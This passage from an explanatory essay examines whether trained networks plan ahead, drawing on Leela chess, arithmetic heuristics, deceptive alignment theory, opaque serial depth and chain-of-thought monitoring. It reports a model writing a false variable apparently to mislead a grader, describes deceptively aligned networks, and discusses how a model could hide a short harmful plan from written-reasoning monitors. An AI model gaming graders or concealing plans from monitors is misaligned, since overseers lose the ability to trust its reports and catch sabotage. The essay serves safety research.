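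More training of the same kind may not solve this problem, because the training signal depends mainly on the network's outputs. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values pressing the button and one that values the light would behave identically and earn the same reward.

Leela sometimes plays a cautious move instead of the winning one. A general habit of caution that usually improves play explains this more simply than a conflicting objective does, and there is no evidence that Leela plans in order to stay safe.

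The false variable that Claude Mythos Preview wrote in its code, apparently to mislead a grader, is a more worrying case. If the description of its activations is accurate, the model was planning how to get a higher grade. That goal would still not conflict with the training objective, because training rewards higher grades. The fault would be in the grading, which failed to capture what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call this an outer alignment problem, unlike an inner alignment problem, in which the network's objective differs from the base objective.

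"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as one of the most dangerous inner alignment failures. A deceptively aligned network has an objective that conflicts with its trainers' but understands its training well enough to behave as they want, because doing so serves its own objective later. It would need to represent its training and plan for what happens afterward, which requires far more than placing boxes or choosing a rhyme.

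### Evidence that ordinary training can produce planners

Jenner and colleagues describe their findings as an existence proof. One clear case is enough to show that a network trained only for good outputs can do more than react. Leela is an especially useful case because its developers built it to win at chess, whereas many earlier examples of learned algorithms came from networks that researchers had trained on simple tasks to study them.

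Hubinger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more planners. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of possibilities that remain. Training has a total of P bits to spend. It can use them to tune responses to N different kinds of situation, or to build a network that does x bits of optimization itself in each situation. Building that ability costs f(x) bits. The total optimization for each situation is:

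(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of run-time optimization uses up ten bits of training, so f(x) = 10x. With five kinds of situation, the total is 200 − x, which is highest with no run-time optimization. With 50 kinds, the total is 20 + 0.8x, which is highest with as much run-time optimization as possible. A more varied environment therefore favors run-time optimization, because training has to divide its tuning among more situations, while a network that plans can apply its full ability to each one.

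The model assumes that every situation needs completely different behavior, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. They suggest that other factors also affect whether a network learns to plan. Pressure toward simple solutions could favor planning, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than a list of turns for one long maze. A network that can save intermediate results, like the recurrent Sokoban agent, has more room to plan. Pressure to answer quickly discourages planning, because it favors working things out during training.

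An existence proof does not show how common or how strong such planning is. Training usually improves a network through small changes, so it may never produce a procedure that helps only when complete. This may be why the models Xu and colleagues tested could carry out longer plans than they could discover through training.

Chess is also a partial test of the theory. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela's network plays far better than most amateurs in a single pass, but researchers have found only limited lookahead and no full tree search. They may have missed it, or strong chess may need less search than people expected. Leela also learned from the results of a hand-written search, so it may have had less need to develop its own.

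### Collections of heuristics

A network may also get good results by combining many simple rules rather than using a general method. The best-documented example is arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit those patterns.

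One neuron in Llama3-8B, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in this range more likely. If a second neuron favored answers ending in 8 and a third favored answers between 140 and 160, 158 would be the only answer that all three make more likely. No neuron has to do the subtraction, and the model doesn't have to work through the digits in order as a person would.

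Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that were relevant to a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

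When the method failed and Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer, the model had enough relevant neurons, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less than when it answered correctly. The same kind of mechanism already produced most of Pythia's accuracy at the earliest point in training that the researchers tested, so it was probably not a late shortcut that replaced a proper algorithm.

If language models do arithmetic this way, apparent lookahead might also be a collection of special cases. This view fits Leela's specialized attention heads, its different behavior in different types of puzzle, and the cautious habits that override its solutions. It also fits the finding that some language models plan in one kind of text but not in another. A collection of narrow mechanisms would be less likely to find an original way around a safeguard.

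But the arithmetic task in these experiments was unusual. Each number was a single token and each problem had one operation, so the models had little need to represent intermediate steps. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that split numbers into digits might work differently. The researchers also chose the categories of heuristic themselves, so the models might divide up the problem in another way.

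The Sokoban agent is harder to explain as a collection of unrelated rules. Each of its connections implements a simple rule about neighboring squares, but the network produces a route by applying these rules repeatedly. Heuristics can therefore be parts of a planning process, so finding them inside a network does not rule out planning.

### Plans too long to keep hidden

Even a network that plans may be unable to plan very far without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses this limit to argue for reading models' written reasoning. A model might write down its thinking because it tends to, which further training could change, or because the task requires more sequential steps than fit into one pass through the network. Sabotage or an attempt by a model to copy itself to another computer would probably require planning and avoiding detection, so the model might have to write down part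 of the plan.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this limit measurable. Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. They count very small steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and allow any number of them to happen in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is:

11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

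T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662 steps. A single layer uses many such steps, so this does not mean Gemma could plan thousands of moves ahead. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, so a longer text barely extends the hidden chain. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and uses each in choosing the next, the whole chain can be about 1,000 times as long, but it passes through text that a monitor can read.

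Complexity theory also suggests that planning needs sequential work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow computation can solve the general planning problem in this model, even with a lot of parallel work. The result is about how difficulty grows in the hardest cases as problems get larger, so we can't use it to work out how many steps a particular model can plan.

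The limit is a reason to monitor written reasoning, but monitoring can still miss short plans. The full-disk plan has only two or three steps, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Even a model that has to write out its reasoning could write only the harmless parts and keep a short harmful part in its activations. Innocent-looking text is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the harmful task requires written reasoning.

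A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case based on written reasoning would need tests showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. Counting steps on graph puzzles is a start, but developers would also have to test the model on harmful tasks, because it may know shortcuts for them.

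### A limit that may not last

Some evidence suggests that models will be able to do more reasoning without writing it out. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at short-range planning, and Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. More control might help a model keep a plan out of its text even when it has to write.

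More hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily require a deeper network, because a better-trained model may make better use of the layers it has. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki nevertheless called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said that it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

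In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule for which points in a computation count as readable. A token counts only if the model learned its ordinary meaning from pre-training and developers have not repurposed it to encode some other kind of data. By this measure, depth in open models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. It could rise sharply in designs that pass activations from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. If such a model had 50 layers and processed 1,000 tokens, the hidden chain could be 50,000 layers long instead of 50.

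Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report this depth, which they can calculate before training, when it is still easy to choose another design. But the measure excludes ordinary reinforcement learning by design, so it would stay the same even if that training made a model's written reasoning impossible to understand. It therefore cannot replace direct tests of what a model can do without writing or of how well monitors work.

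It is also unclear how much of models' growing ability to answer harder questions in one pass comes from planning. A model can improve because it knows more or does more in parallel, without representing a longer sequence of future actions. Larger models gained little planning depth on star graphs, and size alone did not lead models to store a planned rhyme at the line break.

If more reasoning does move into the activations, monitors might be able to follow it there. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that write their reasoning with models that keep it in their activations. It reports that whether the hidden reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the type of monitor. The tasks included math and question answering, where monitoring is much easier than when a model is trying to conceal a plan.
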